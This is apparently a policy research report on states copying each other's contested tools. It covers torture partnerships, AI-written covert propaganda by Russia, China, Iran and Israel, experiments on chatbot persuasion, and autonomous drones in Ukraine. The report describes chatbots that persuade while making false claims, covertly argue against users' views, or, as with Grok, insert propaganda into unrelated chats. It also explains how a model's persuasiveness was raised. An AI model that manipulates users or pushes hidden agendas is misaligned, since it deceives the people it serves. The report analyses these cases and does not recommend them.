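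In *Partners in Crime* (2018), Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink (the co-author of the theory of norm cascades) compared the human rights records of states that took part in the programme with those of states that did not, before and after it began. The records of participating states got worse by comparison. *Breaking the Ban?* (2019), also by Schmidt and Sikkink, found no change in human rights trends worldwide. The harm was concentrated in participating states without strong legal protections at home.

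Nearly every government knew about the American programme, so if the American example or legal argument had been enough, states that had only read about the prisons should have become more abusive too. The damage seems to have come mainly from working with the CIA, which could bring a security service money, training and some protection from American criticism, and probably less from precedent.

Schmidt and Sikkink's method leaves some doubt because the CIA didn't choose its partners at random. A government facing a growing terrorist threat had reasons both to help the Americans and to mistreat its own prisoners. Comparing each country with its own past accounts for lasting differences between countries, but not for a threat that grew at the same time as the programme.

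Most of these states were also American partners rather than rivals, so the result does not show that Russia or China would have tortured fewer people if the CIA had tortured none. Similarly, the American legal argument for drone strikes influenced Britain and Australia more than Russia or China.

### What went with returned restraint?

| Case | Could outsiders check? | Where the others' interests lay | Pressure on them | What they did |
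|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | They could see break-ins but often not the purpose | Theft was useful, but Xi wanted control of the hackers | Indictments and threatened sanctions | China cut back, then resumed |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | Soviet generals and scientists both wanted the programme | None while it stayed secret | The Soviet Union expanded in secret |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Russia and China wanted to be able to attack American satellites | A UN vote | Russia and China refused to join |
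| Torture, after 2001 (rule broken) | Only through leaks and investigations | Partners gained from working with the CIA | Little from Washington | Partners' records worsened, but the world trend did not change |

China in 2015 was the only rival to hold back in return, even temporarily. It faced a specific threat of sanctions, and holding back also suited Xi's plans for the army. Neither was true when the Soviet Union ignored Nixon's example or when Russia and China refused the anti-satellite pledge.

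Verification alone matters less than the theory might suggest. Of the three promises, the anti-satellite pledge was the easiest to check, yet neither rival joined it. China cut back its commercial hacking under an agreement that outsiders could only partly check. Verification makes a promise believable, but it doesn't make a rival want to hold back too. It may still be necessary when the stakes are high, as the biological weapons case suggests, because a state that can cheat undetected has no penalty to fear.

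Four cases are too few to determine which condition led to the one partial success. Sanctions and Xi's own interest were both present, so either might have been enough alone, or both might have been needed. The cases also differ in many other ways, including how useful the tool was and how hostile the two governments were. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a democracy's good example is usually enough to make rivals hold back.

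They could also miss some cases where restraint worked, because a weapon that a government never tried to build leaves nothing to find. Meselson believes that many countries would have had vigorous biological weapons programmes if the United States had kept its own. He doesn't name them, but if he is right, the main benefit of Nixon's decision was restraint by countries that were never America's chief rival, even though the Soviet Union cheated.

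## Who used persuasive AI first, and are rivals reacting to each other?

In the spring of 2024, operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel were all using one American company's language models to write covert propaganda. Stuxnet and the armed Predator each had a clear first user, and other states took years to follow. But several governments, or companies working for them, got persuasive AI as a commercial product at about the same time, so a state that adopted it second may not have been imitating the first. Rivals' reactions also depend on how well the product works, because they have little reason to copy or counter a tool that changes nobody's mind.

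### How persuasive is a chatbot?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for about nine minutes and rated the statement again. A model's effect is the gap between these people's average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Among the developers' own versions of the models, the most persuasive was a March 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an effect of 11.8 points. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

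The models persuaded mainly by making a lot of checkable claims. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the models that made the most claims also made more errors. The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were 62 per cent accurate when it was told to use facts, and 78 per cent accurate under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

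A study in *Nature* by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that this was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many cases. About a third of the shift lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political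 opinions*. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Campaigns already have other ways to persuade people, so the fairer test is to compare chatbots with those. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign video on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. The video lasted a minute at most, and the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, so some of the difference may come from length. Chen, Kalla and Le also found that the instruction to use facts, which had worked so well in the British experiments, made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

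AI also out-persuaded human experts. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved people 4.6 points further. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. A government that already employs hundreds of trolls would therefore gain mainly by producing more text in each conversation, and would no longer need the trolls.

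Influence operations often aim to change what people do as well as what they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a short AI conversation made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. This suggests AI may be better at mobilising a government's existing opponents than at creating new ones.

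### What happens when nobody pays people to listen?

All these experiments paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the conversation isn't guaranteed. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For the first four weeks, it didn't try to persuade anyone. For the next eight, some participants' chatbots argued against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and, at the end, one openly persuasive conversation.

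Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the proposal, stealth persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the reason is that 40 per cent of the stealth group never met the argument at all, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to bring it up. The effect on those who did meet it can be estimated by dividing the average effect by the extra share of people whom the experiment reached, here 51 percentage points:

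$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing mention is much weaker than a long argument. Participants in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment used one restrained instruction on one issue, and a company that retrained its model to persuade might do better. Velez and colleagues also note that one point could matter in a close election. But a foreign government has a harder task than a chatbot company, because it first has to find people who will talk to its fake accounts.

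### Known uses by states

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five operations that the company disrupted in the previous three months. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Their operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix computer code. Some published the model's refusals by mistake. None of the operations relied on AI alone. On a six-step scale of impact, none got beyond the second step, meaning they posted on several platforms but did not spread into real communities.

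STOIC, a commercial company, ran the Israeli operation, and OpenAI did not attribute it to the Israeli government. The New York Times reported days later that an Israeli ministry had commissioned the campaign, which the ministry denied.

The operation that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, calls PRISONBREAK has a closer link to a government. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced more than 50 fake profiles on X that posed as Iranians and urged revolt. The profiles dated from 2023 but were almost entirely inactive until January 2025. On 23 June 2025, during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners, from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 one of the profiles posted an AI-generated video of a blast at the prison gate, and several news organisations republished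 it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. Within half an hour of the last strike, the network was telling people in Tehran that the area was safe and urging them to go and free the prisoners.

Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, was most likely responsible, largely because the operators seem to have known about the bombing beforehand. One post calling people to the prison got 46,000 views, but the others got very few, and no crowd came.

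In the war that began on 28 February 2026, both sides used such material openly. China Military's *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), an article from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the White House posted AI-generated videos that mixed footage of air strikes with popular entertainment. Its examples splice in clips from *Top Gun*, *Braveheart* and a SpongeBob cartoon, which requires only ordinary editing, so the American side may have used less AI than the article implies. Explosive Media mocked the American and Israeli leaders with AI-generated cartoons in the style of Lego. Its representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer.

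Two other cases help date the use of persuasive AI. Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet and began using generative AI in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found the new articles as persuasive as the older ones. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state. The documents describe AI-run fake personas, work related to Taiwan's 2024 election and profiles of more than a hundred members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied doing election work.

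OpenAI has continued to close accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links a content farm to Rybar, a Russian network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's February 2026 statement that ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Of two later OpenAI reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers accounts that were probably Chinese, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts from Russia.

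The earliest entry below is a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from the third week of Russia's invasion. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) attributes such videos to Russia.

| Date | Where the evidence points | Use of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Russia | Video of Zelenskyy telling soldiers to lay down their arms | Byman and colleagues |
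| From September 2023 | Russia | Articles for DCWeekly | Wack and colleagues |
| 2024 | China | Personas and profiles (GoLaxy) | Vanderbilt University |
| By May 2024 | Russia, China, Iran | Comments, articles and translations | OpenAI |
| By May 2024 | Israel (STOIC) | Articles and comments | OpenAI |
| From January 2025 | Israel, most likely | Fake videos for Iranians | Fittarelli and colleagues |
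| By October 2025 | Russia, probably | Instructions for video models | OpenAI |
| By February 2026 | Russia | Content farm linked to Rybar | OpenAI |
| By February 2026 | China | Editing reports on covert operations | Bloomberg Government |
| From March 2026 | United States | Official war videos | China Military |
| By April 2026 | Iran | Lego-style war cartoons | China Military |
| By June 2026 | China, probably | Posts on American debates about AI | OpenAI |
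| By August 2026 | Russia | Promotion of an "expert community" based in Israel | OpenAI |

### Was Russia first?

By these dates, Russia went first, with video in 2022 and written propaganda in 2023. But most of the dates mark when someone exposed an operation, which may have been using AI for months by then. The New York Times put the start of the STOIC campaign in October 2023, a month after DCWeekly switched to AI, but nobody has published when STOIC began using AI.

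No one can see every operation, either. A company sees only what its own customers ask for, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. A model that runs on the operator's own computer leaves no record with any company. For earlier tools, the openness of democracies probably made their programmes easier to find. For persuasive AI, authoritarian programmes could be the ones more likely to be found, because OpenAI describes its task as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", and none of the operations in the table that it exposed was American. Yet the US military had been running fake accounts for over a decade, and Byman and colleagues note that US Special Operations Command was reportedly considering deepfakes.

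The answer also depends on the definition. Accounts linked to the French military used AI-generated faces in 2020, and covert pro-American accounts had them by 2022. If a fake face counts as persuasive AI, people working for democracies were among the early users. But a fake face only disguises the speaker, so the deepfake of Zelenskyy is a better candidate for the first use. By that standard, Russia was the first publicly known user, though nobody can say whether others used persuasive AI earlier.

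### Reaction or parallel adoption?

Criminals make a useful comparison group because foreign propaganda gives them no reason to use AI. One scam network that OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT to pose as a dating agency and entrap young men in Indonesia. State-linked operators wanted much the same thing from the models: more text with fewer mistakes in foreign languages. Those benefits are enough reason for a propaganda office to adopt AI, even without anyone else's example.

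When Russia began using AI for persuasion, there was no known American AI campaign for it to respond to. Russia used AI as a new way to pursue existing efforts. Researchers already knew about Doppelganger, one of the two Russian operations that OpenAI disrupted in 2024, and the deepfake of Zelenskyy served a war that was already under way.

The best evidence on China comes from the user who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations, because such reports are closer to private planning papers than a spokesman's statements are. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI saw them as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. That effort, by a police force pursuing its own critics abroad, was not a response to the Pentagon. The plan against Japan's prime minister did target a democracy, but no public evidence suggests that a Japanese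 or American AI campaign provoked it.

Israel and Iran are more likely to have reacted to each other, because they have fought two wars in the period and each tries to influence the other's public. But STOIC and an Iranian operation used OpenAI's models within the same few months of 2024, which left little time for either to learn from the other. Iran's AI videos of 2026 came after PRISONBREAK but do not resemble it. PRISONBREAK's operators pretended to be Iranians talking to Iranians, whereas Explosive Media made satire about America and Israel that Iranian embassies could share under their own names.

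The war videos come closest to a direct exchange. China Military presents the Lego cartoons as a response to the White House's posts, and both sides packaged the war as entertainment. But the cartoons are more about oil prices and the reasons for the war than about the White House's videos, and the bombing of Iran was enough to provoke them. American posts may have influenced the style of Iran's propaganda, but they can't have accelerated Iran's use of AI, since an Iranian operation was using it two years earlier.

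The Chinese article is a kind of reaction to the American videos. It uses them to criticise Washington but does not claim that China has a right to do the same. China responded in the same way when the Pentagon's fake accounts were exposed.

### Does first use matter less when anyone can have the tool?

First use mattered for cyber weapons partly because it let rivals capture code they could not buy. Persuasive models are sold publicly, and a free one may be nearly as good. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen replies would most change a person's mind, then had a small version of Llama send that reply. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, as good as or better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The experiments also suggest that training a model with ten times the computing power adds only 1.6 points, so a lead in AI brings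 a modest lead in persuasion.

Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that professional operators may prefer to run open models on their own machines, because a company that hosts a model can detect them and cut them off. He thinks such an operation could run on a single laptop. If he is right, a democracy's choice to use or refuse persuasive AI would not change whether its rivals have that capability.

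Demonstration doesn't need first use here. Several of the researchers behind the Llama result work at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, and they published their code. Anyone who wanted to know how to make a chatbot more persuasive could learn more from their paper than from PRISONBREAK. (Publication also helps defenders, and the basic method was already well known.)

A rival can't download an audience or advance knowledge of an air strike. The Evin video fooled journalists partly because it appeared while the bombs were falling, about a minute before the first real footage that Citizen Lab could find. Others could copy this combination of bombing and fake video, so first use could still affect how a rival runs its operations.

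Popular chatbots already have the audience that troll farms lack. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. A government could pressure a company to do something subtler. China comes closest, since its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, though the rules control what chatbots may say in China more than they persuade foreigners. The first government to use a popular chatbot this way would have an advantage that rivals could not buy, and a precedent might matter more here. Velez and colleagues think independent audits could detect such persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers.

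### Should democracies use it?

In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Yayboke argues that the United States should go on the offensive, and that the choice of audience and moment matters as much as the message. AI agents could map which sites and accounts people in a closed country follow, monitor them continuously, and suggest when and where to post. Under Yayboke's proposal, humans would check the work at several points, and the government would not use the tools at home or encourage harm to civilians. Yayboke is also the chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, which may benefit if the government takes the advice.

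Yayboke is right that reaching people is the hard part. But PRISONBREAK had excellent timing and put its posts into large communities on X, and still drew little genuine engagement. It also told civilians that a prison was safe minutes after an air raid, which Yayboke's rule on civilian harm should forbid. An operation timed to military strikes will tend to send people towards danger. Iran's open cartoons did better. Posts from Iranian embassies and other official accounts collected about 900 million views in the war's first 50 days, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank whose figures China Military cites. Interest in the war accounts for part of that total, and views don't show that anyone changed their mind, but they don't support the idea that a government needs secrecy to be seen.

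Byman and colleagues would allow government deepfakes in rare cases but oppose them by default. They think the public will usually find out, and that a government caught lying loses credibility on everything from vaccines to threats of war. Corrupt officials could also then dismiss real evidence as fake. They want a group from several departments, with someone from civil society, to consider how many people would see each proposed deepfake, how the adversary might react and whether anyone could trace it. They might accept a video shown to a single leader before an invasion, such as one of a Russian general voicing disloyalty to Putin.

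The Evin video would have failed this review. Its audience was the whole internet, and BBC Persian exposed it. No public case tests the narrower use, so we don't know whether a leader would believe such a video and react as intended. The American military ran its vaccine campaign despite objections from the State Department, which shows a weakness in the procedure: a review protects a government's credibility only if the reviewers can block an operation.

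Plummer (2025), in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, proposes an outright ban on deepfake campaigns, synthetic personas and AI-amplified propaganda, while allowing AI that detects foreign disinformation. This is partly because American use would "invite reciprocal campaigns from both adversaries and allies alike". There is little evidence for that prediction so far. Russia, China and Iran were using AI for covert propaganda by early 2024 without an American campaign to reciprocate, and a US ban would not have stopped them.

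The ban is easier to defend than this argument for it. Covert accounts have attracted few people, with or without AI, and exposure harms democracies in ways it mostly doesn't harm Russia and Iran. On present evidence, the United States would lose little by following Plummer's rule. That assessment would change if someone showed that fake personas could hold long conversations with large numbers of willing foreigners, since the experiments suggest such conversations persuade people. Olejnik expects operations of that kind soon, but none of the cases in the table is known to have achieved this.

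## How fast do warring armies copy each other's autonomous weapons?

People who run fake accounts hide their methods, which makes the first use of persuasive AI hard to date. Drones leave better evidence, because soldiers post video of their attacks and the enemy collects the wreckage. Russia and Ukraine have been taking each other's drones apart since 2022, so for several innovations we can estimate which army went first and how long the other took to follow. Because Ukraine's status as a democracy is arguable, the war is better evidence of how fast armies follow each other than of how first use by democracies affects their adversaries.

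### Degrees of autonomy

Most drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, usually straight into the target. An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link, and both armies jam radio heavily. Much of the work on autonomy is an attempt to let drones operate without that link.

- Autonomous navigation keeps a drone on course when jamming cuts off its pilot or its satellite positioning.
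- Terminal guidance takes over for the last stretch. The pilot marks a target, and software steers the drone into it even if the link fails.
- Autonomous target selection leaves the choice to the software, which searches an area and attacks what it finds.

In this report, as in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a drone counts as an autonomous weapon only if it selects targets autonomously. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukraine has no legal definition and that Ukrainians often call any unmanned system autonomous, so the label alone is weak evidence that a system meets this definition.

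Terminal guidance can be crude. The software on Russia's cheap Molniya drone follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising what it is, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). A Ukrainian soldier quoted in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) had seen AI guidance lock on to a target "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not".

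### The Harpy and the Libyan case

Weapons that choose their own targets are older than the AI now in drones. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead and a radar receiver. Its operators send it to an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there for hours and dives on a radar if one switches on. The operators choose the area and the type of radar, but nobody approves the particular target.

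China bought Harpy radar-hunting drones from Israel in 1994. About ten years later, Washington pressed Israel not to upgrade them, fearing that China would use them in a war over Taiwan. By 2017 China was displaying its own radar-hunting drone, the ASN-301, which looks very much like the Harpy. Copying is the most likely explanation because China had the original to study, but nobody has published a comparison of the two drones' internal parts like the one that tied the Jian exploit to the NSA. Any copying took at most the 23 years between purchase and display, and may have taken less, because an army can keep a weapon for years before showing it.

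In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had used drones in 2020 to hunt down retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and described it as an autonomous weapon that needs no link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the Kargu-2 was choosing its own targets that day or that it killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to pick the target. Libya is therefore only a possible first case of a machine deciding to kill people, although many news outlets reported it as the first.

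### Who went first in Ukraine?

Sources disagree about whether Ukraine used FPV attack drones before Russia did. CNAS credits Ukraine with pioneering them and calls Russia a "fast follower" that used them against Ukraine's counteroffensive in summer 2023. The Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, says both armies began using them in late 2022. According to *Aerial Drones in the Ukraine War*, Russia's defense ministry lagged behind its field commanders in adopting drones for more than a year after the invasion.

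Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones, which unreel a thin glass thread that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. They are slower than ordinary FPV drones, and the thread can lead the enemy back to the pilot. Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, dates the first Russian cases to March 2024. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) reports that Russia first deployed a model at scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region. Other dates range from sporadic use in 2022 to autumn 2024. The dates may differ partly because analysts recognised the drones by video that stayed clear despite interference, as RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024) explains, and Russia decided when to publish the video.

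Ukrainian units were receiving fibre-optic drones by February 2025. A month later a leading Ukrainian drone commander estimated that only one drone unit in ten was using them effectively.

Neither side clearly led in terminal guidance. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. Russia's Molniya appeared in battle that May, and its makers added homing early in its development. Some claims about individual attacks are disputed. The Russian company ZALA Aero publicised a strike by its Lancet drone on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

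Ukraine was the first to create a separate branch of its armed forces for drones. President Zelenskyy ordered it on 6 February 2024 and Ukraine established it on 11 June, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (2024). Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a Russian equivalent that December, and the Kyiv Independent's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* reports that its first regiments had formed by 12 November 2025.

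The evidence on autonomous target selection is the most disputed. Ukrainian specialists who examined Russian V2U drones brought down in October and November 2025 found a powerful Nvidia computer for image recognition but no modem or other means of contacting an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Earlier, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians and then attacked. This incident is weaker evidence than the missing modems, because V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator could have been involved.

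Ukraine may have done this earlier on a small scale. New Scientist reported in October 2023 that the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had attacked without human approval. But CSIS found in March 2025, based on dozens of interviews, that humans were still making the decisions to attack.

| Innovation | Ukraine | Russia | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drones | By late 2022 | Late 2022 or by summer 2023 | None to about 8 months | Institute for the Study of War; CNAS |
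| Fibre-optic control | By February 2025 | March 2024; at scale in August 2024 | 6 to 11 months | Espreso; Kyiv Independent |
| AI terminal guidance | 2024 | 2024 | Too short to measure | CSIS; Bondar |
| Separate drone branch | Ordered February 2024, established June 2024 | Announced December 2024, formed by November 2025 | 10 months to announce, up to 17 to form | Institute for the Study of War; Kyiv Independent |
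| Autonomous target selection | Company claim, 2023 | Probably 2025 | Unknown | New Scientist; Bondar |

Explosive naval drones took much longer to copy. Ukraine attacked Russia's fleet at Sevastopol with them in October 2022, and Russia did not announce a successful attack of its own until August 2025. Ukraine has few warships to sink, so Russia had less use for the weapon. Russia now wants them for wider purposes, and its navy is creating attack units in every fleet, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*.

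### Copying or parallel development?

The case for copying is strongest for Russia's drone branch. Putin announced the plan when a journalist asked whether Russia should follow Ukraine's example. A Ukrainian official later said Russia had copied Ukraine, while Putin said in June 2025, "I don't think we're lagging behind in any way" (quoted in The Insider). Both men had motives for their claims, and the order of events is better evidence than either statement. But Russia filled the new branch largely with its own people and methods. Its flagship, a combat unit and training centre called Rubicon, dates from August 2024. FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes it as partly a reaction to Ukrainian drone units, and Bondar traces its training to Russian volunteer schools and its first operators to existing volunteer formations.

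Ukraine seems to have copied the idea of fibre-optic drones but not the design. Wiggins (2026), in the *InterAgency Journal*, reports that Russian engineers fill the hollow core of the fibre spool with explosives, while Ukrainian engineers put electronics there. The principle was already known, since American TOW anti-tank missiles trailed guidance wires during the Cold War, but Ukraine had to learn that the extra weight was worth carrying. According to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*, Kyiv at first saw no need for such drones and changed its mind as jamming got worse. Russian success in Kursk probably hastened that change, perhaps by several months.

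The two armies seem to have developed terminal guidance in parallel. Both faced the same jamming, and by 2023 both were trying to use AI to overcome it. ZALA appears to have taken the Lancet's software from its civilian drones, which inspect energy sites, so it didn't need to copy Ukraine. When two armies work on the same problem with the same parts, a short lag between them is weak evidence that one sped up the other.

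Russian and Ukrainian drones use some of the same parts, including Nvidia's Jetson computers. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones, more than half of them from US companies. Finding a Jetson in a Russian V2U drone shows that Russia can get round sanctions, but not that it learned anything from a captured Ukrainian drone.

Each side's conduct can also influence how the other uses its drones. AI Frontiers reports that Russian troops have used civilian clothes and vehicles, and that Ukraine has changed its drone training to treat more ambiguous targets as threats. "We must respond accordingly", one Ukrainian soldier said. The change in training is retaliation for Russian tactics on the ground rather than for Russian AI, but it makes terminal guidance more dangerous for civilians.

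### What had the drones achieved by 2026?

The best figures are for autonomous navigation. CSIS reports that it raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs on average five to ten drones per success without the software and fewer than two with it. This roughly agrees with CSIS's separate finding that missions which once took eight or nine drones now often take one or two.

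These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who sell the software. They also measure arrival within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so they overstate precise hits. There is no comparable figure for the V2U.

AI has also made some jobs easier. CSIS reports that software recognises targets in combat at an average range of one kilometre, up from 300 metres, and that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. By contrast, soldiers cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, say FPV pilots need about three months to become even minimally effective.

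But most drones still depend on their pilots. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about half a per cent of its output that year. By 2025 Ukraine was making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots that year. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes AI guidance modules, called the state of drone swarms "overstated".

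Bondar says every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone now has basic AI. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. The basic Molniya cost around $300 at first, while a Lancet costs about $50,000, which helps explain why simple guidance on cheap drones has spread faster than more ambitious systems.

### Why did they copy so quickly?

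The Russian and Ukrainian armies see every day what each other's weapons can do, and both can buy the parts, including reels of optical fibre from the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. CSIS says an enemy can copy drone hardware in weeks, though encryption makes software slower to copy. Armies can also buy finished weapons quickly. Russia received its first Iranian Shaheds in mid-August 2022, and the first documented use in Ukraine came a month later, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

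Urgency matters at least as much as knowledge. Steckler reports that Ukraine cut its testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it", a soldier told him. Russia lets volunteers build drones in garages and then pays to mass-produce the ones that work, as it did with the Molniya. But senior Ukrainians at first resisted both FPV and fibre-optic drones because they looked low-tech, and later gave in to demand from the front.

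### Would a peacetime rival be as fast?

Warring armies probably copy each other's weapons faster than outside groups do. Hezbollah, fighting a different war, was adopting fibre-optic drones in April 2026, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026). That was 20 months after Russia deployed them at scale, whereas Ukraine had begun to follow within six months.

The United States shows how slow a rich military can be to field autonomous weapons when it isn't fighting a major war of its own. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine.

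Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the causes into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Several would slow an army that already had a perfect copy of its rival's drone:

- Small drones can't carry much computing power, and the best object-detection models that run on such hardware perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions.
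- The US Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Crews began leaving the Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025.
- American rules limit Chinese parts in weapons. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States was 100 times more expensive.
- During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.
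- Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire. Autonomy saves little time if a commander still has to approve each attack.

Some of these delays are worth keeping. Steckler criticises the Pentagon's 2025 decision to cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent, arguing that soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust. There are also exceptions to these delays, such as LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed.

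Steckler expects a total war with a country such as China to lower most of the barriers. Building missing factories and finding substitutes for Chinese parts would still take time, and fitting the new systems into the whole force would remain complex. The lags measured in Ukraine are therefore a better guide to how quickly rivals copy each other in wartime than in peacetime. A government at peace can study a rival's weapon and build a few without fielding it widely, so a gap of years before a war could shrink to months soon after it starts.

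## How has China responded to American military AI?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not fought a major war in nearly fifty years and learn mostly by reading about other countries' wars, especially America's. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, study each other's drones by collecting the wreckage. Chinese officers and engineers publish many of their conclusions, so outsiders can follow the PLA's opinions fairly well. Outsiders know much less about what the PLA buys, and a change in its purchases or training would be better evidence of American influence than any article.

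### A strategy and a game of Go

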